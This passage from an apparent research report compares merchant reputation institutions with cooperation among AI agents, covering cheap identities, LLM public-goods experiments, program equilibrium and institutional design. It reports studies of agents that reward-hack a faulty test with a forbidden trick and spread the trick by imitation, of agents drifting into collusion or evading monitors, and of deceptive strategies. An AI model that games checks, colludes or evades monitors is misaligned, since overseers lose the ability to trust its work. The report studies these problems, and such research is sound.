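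Players could deter this if they all defected forever after a single defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. The better solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Honest newcomers suffer this too, because established players cannot tell them from cheats who have changed their names. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time to make changing names unprofitable. The population then loses about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

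The same problem affects the private court that Milgrom and colleagues modelled, in which a cheat pays a judgment because an unpaid one would end his trade for good. The following extension is this report's own. Suppose that a cheat can return at the next meeting under a new name, at a cost of k, and that other traders treat the new name like any other with a clean record. Refusing to pay then costs him only δk, so he pays a judgment J only if

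f(J) ≤ δk,

where f(J) is what paying costs him. The judgment still has to outweigh the extra gain from cheating, α − 1, and be large enough for the victim to find complaining worthwhile. Deterrence therefore needs

δk ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The original condition also remains, because a cheat whose future trade is worth less than the judgment will simply leave.

In the example where cheating brings 7, δ is 0.9 and an honest trade earns 0.67 after the fee for consulting the judge, both α − 1 and f(C) are 6. So k must be at least 6/0.9, or 6.67, which means a new name must cost at least as much as ten honest trades earn. If new names are free, no cheat pays any judgment, so the court is useless.

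If k is an entry fee, honest newcomers have to pay it too. In this example, the fee would take nearly all of the 6.7 (0.67/0.1) that a newcomer can expect to earn in total. At a δ of 0.95, it would take a little under half. A refundable deposit would cost honest traders less, because they would lose only the use of the money. But someone would have to hold the deposits and decide who forfeits them, which would give the judge a power to collect that the model was meant to do without.

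A fixed restart cost also deters cheating less as an agent grows more successful. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 5 per cent fee on the money it handles and could run off with half. If it handled 100, it would gain 45 more in that period by stealing than by being honest. If it handled 1,000, it would gain 450 more. A restart cost of 100 would outweigh the first gain but not the second. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider deposits that grow with the business an agent handles, though these also make honest work more expensive.

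Evidence from a working system suggests that cheap names are a serious problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a public registry where AI agents can obtain an identity and collect reviews. The registry runs on three blockchains and had 173,473 registrations by May 2026. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about 5 cents on the most expensive blockchain and less than half a cent on the others. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers on each blockchain as coordinated fakes. The registry's summary score was a simple average with almost no limit on the size of a rating, so a single rating of about −155,000 could have reduced the most-reviewed agent's score from 99.9 to zero.

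Most of the registered identities were placeholders, so this is better evidence about the registry than about how working agents treat each other. The registry's designers also expected other services to filter the reviews, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that no scoring rule can resist fake identities if it treats all participants alike. Some rules that treat participants differently can. For example, a score can start from participants the user already trusts. The Maghribis did something similar when they relied on letters from people they knew.

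As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary give each person only one name per community, using encryption so that the intermediary could not tell which name belonged to whom. This restores full cooperation in their model, but the intermediary must be able to tell when the same person asks for a second name. As *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes, an operator can duplicate an agent at almost no cost, and methods for proving that a user is a unique human don't work for software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified human principal, so that others can see when a dozen favorable reviews come from one owner. That could work well, but the agents' private order would then depend on an identity system that people run.

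### Finding one institution among many

Some artificial agents have found ways to sustain cooperation. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and CoopEval's language models wrote contracts that made cooperation worthwhile. These results are the best reasons to think that agents can discover an institution by learning or reasoning.

Huynh and colleagues found much less flexibility. In their game, contributing an equal share is worthwhile only if the risk of losing everything is above one half. Below that, the group does best if nobody contributes. Yet four of the five models contributed almost exactly the same below this point as above it. In earlier research with the same rules, people responded much more to the risk. Half of the groups contributed enough to meet the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it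 was 10 per cent.

A very cautious player might contribute its share even at low risk, so contributing the same amount at every risk level is not conclusive by itself. The results with scripted partners are harder to explain by caution. When all five partners contributed nothing, the group could not reach the target, but Qwen3-235B still contributed an average of 12.1 units after this had become certain. Across 1,000 games with various scripted partners, the models played the best response in 186, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute an equal share. When asked separately, several models could correctly say which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

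These were inexpensive models, and two of them ran without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may adapt better. GPT-5.6 Luna did adapt when told that only its own payoff mattered, contributing 7.7 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent. Still, the results show that a group can look cooperative when its members simply contribute their share whatever happens. Such agents will not punish a cheat or design a better rule.

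Better reasoning would still leave the agents with too many solutions. At 90 per cent risk, any division of the 120 units is an equilibrium as long as nobody contributes more than 36. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. A player can work this out and still not know what to do, because the right choice depends on what the others expect. Merchants had the same difficulty, and the Maghribis and the Genoese seem to have settled on different solutions.

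Language models might coordinate more easily than people, because similar training could give them similar expectations. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, no model contributed less, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed exactly its share. But an equal split is an obvious choice, and questions such as what counts as a late delivery or how long a boycott should last have no equally obvious answer. Groups that mix models can also fail because of small differences in behavior. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but five Gemini players and one Qwen3-235B player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

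This premise is therefore most plausible for simple rules among similar agents, and least plausible where agents come from different developers and have no way to agree on terms.

### What selection and imitation keep

Agents that don't find a good institution by reasoning might still find one by accident and keep it because it works. In CoopEval, selection among models made three of the supplied mechanisms work better.

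The title of a study by Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, suggests further support. They turned seven historical forms of government into rules for how a team of language-model agents should divide up work. The agents then did office tasks such as drafting emails and summarising data. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for some of the designs:

| Design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
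|---|---|---|---|
| Tang China: a reviewer can send plans back | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Edo Japan: separate domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Mongol Empire: work passes along a chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| United States: five checkpoints | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| One agent alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |

The best design differed for each model and beat the worst by at least 57 percentage points. With Kimi K2.5, the Tang reviewer sometimes rejected a plan fifteen times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. On a second, harder set of tasks, the gap between the best and worst designs was 8 to 12 points.

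But Fei and colleagues wrote every institution in this experiment, and no agent chose, changed or copied one. The agents also shared a goal, so none had a reason to cheat. The study does suggest that some institutions work much better than others, at least on some tasks, which would give selection a basis for favoring them. It also suggests that selection would lead different agents to different institutions, which is evidence against convergence on a single one.

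Selection can also favour agents that undermine cooperation. In Huynh and colleagues' game, an agent that contributes less than the others in its group earns more than they do, even if the group does badly as a result. The researchers simulated a population in which agents tended to copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others in its group. At 90 per cent risk, groups then met the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers chose the model at random.

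In a population of thirty agents that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. In such a population, an agent that lets its own group fail must also compete with agents from groups that succeeded. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) makes the general point that competition within groups may favour selfish strategies, while competition between groups often favours cooperative ones.

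Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups, which leaves fewer differences between groups for selection to act on. This may explain why cooperation did worse as numbers grew in Willis and colleagues' simulations, which seems to contradict Huynh and colleagues' result. Willis and colleagues scored each outcome from 0 per cent, the lowest total the players could earn, to 100 per cent, the highest. With groups of four, imitation led to a score of 65 per cent in a public goods game and 57 per cent in a game where a threshold number of players had to contribute. With groups of 64, the scores were 4 and 23 per cent, and only about one user in ten still asked for strategies that put the group first.

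Imitation can spread cheating as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that rejected correct code. Agents could pass only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The overall share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds.

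In a separate experiment with smaller teams, an AI reviewer rejected almost every attempt to cheat, but a third of the agents that saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Merchants who heard about a cheat mainly learned whom to avoid, whereas these agents also learned how to cheat. Explicit warnings from honest agents helped more, and kept cheating in the networks to 12 per cent.

All the agents in the networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of them cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, never copied the trick and reported the faulty test every time. Whether cheating spreads depends on the agent and the task. But the networks show that agents may copy whatever passes the check, whether or not it is good for the group.

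Selection will therefore keep a good institution only if groups that have one gain members or resources at the expense of groups that don't, and cheats within a group don't gain even faster. Even among people, this selection can take a very long time, as North's example of the bazaar shows.

### Cheaper ways to cooperate

Merchants needed boycotts and courts partly because they couldn't see into each other's minds. Programs can sometimes do something close to that. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who each hand a program to a computer, which lets the programs read one another before they move. In a single round of the parcel traders' game, each player could submit this program:

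*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit it, they cooperate and each get 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players can cooperate this way without meeting again, knowing each other's reputations or having a judge.

This program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two players who both want to cooperate will defect if one of them has added a blank line. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. For example, a program could cooperate without running a simulation one time in a hundred, and otherwise simulate its opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. Because each program sometimes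 skips the simulation, two such programs don't simulate each other for ever. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to approximately interpret each other's code.

Letting players read each other's code doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself, a result similar to the folk theorem for repeated games. A general result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) implies that programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs that could read each other's code, and some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive.

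The method also suits short programs much better than language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as they would a contract, and on private instructions that can differ between two copies. And somebody has to guarantee that the program on display is the one that runs. Program equilibrium therefore replaces the court with a trusted computer, which is an easy substitute only if the agents already have one.

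Enforcement by human operators may be a more important alternative. An operator can shut down an agent that cheats, or take away its access to money and tools. If every agent has an identifiable owner, a victim can also complain to the owner or sue. Agents would then have little reason to develop boycotts or courts of their own, just as merchants at the Champagne fairs could leave much of the enforcement to the count's officials.

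But an operator whose agent profits by cheating may not want to stop it. The operators then face the same problem the merchants did, although they can turn to the courts. Lawsuits cost too much for small claims, as Masten and Prüfer's model of courts and reputation shows, and agents might make thousands of small deals a day. The premise that no cheaper solution would work is therefore most likely to hold for frequent, low-value trade between agents with different owners, and is much weaker where one company runs all the agents.

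### The case for designing institutions

Several researchers argue that people should build institutions for artificial agents rather than wait to see whether any develop. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), notes that agents which behave well individually can still do harm together, for example by exhausting a shared resource. It therefore recommends testing the "model-in-institution", and varying the resource, the mix of agents and the method of enforcement as well as the model. It recommends sanctions that are understandable to agents, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than more punishment. Reversibility would have mattered to Abun ben Zedaka, who seems to have kept losing business after he cleared his name.

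In a companion to their experiment on collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that training alone can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may acquire goals its developers did not intend and treat written rules as obstacles. Agents that behave well individually may also drift into collusion. They propose a public set of rules that specifies who may act, what monitors can observe, what penalty each violation carries and how to record the evidence. The aim is to make compliance the most profitable choice, whatever an agent's goals.

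Their market experiment gives this some support, since enforced rules greatly reduced collusion and a written ban did not. But penalties work only on agents that care about what the penalties take away, and a capable agent might learn to evade the monitor. Fei and colleagues' results also suggest that designers would need to retest their rules whenever the underlying model changes. Designers also have interests of their own, as the officials who controlled the fishery at Mawelle did.

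In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes seven principles, including reciprocal contributions, accountable authority and human direction. He also suggests running matched populations of agents under different institutions and comparing the results. Adding a population with memory and a way to communicate but no institution would test whether the agents develop one on their own.
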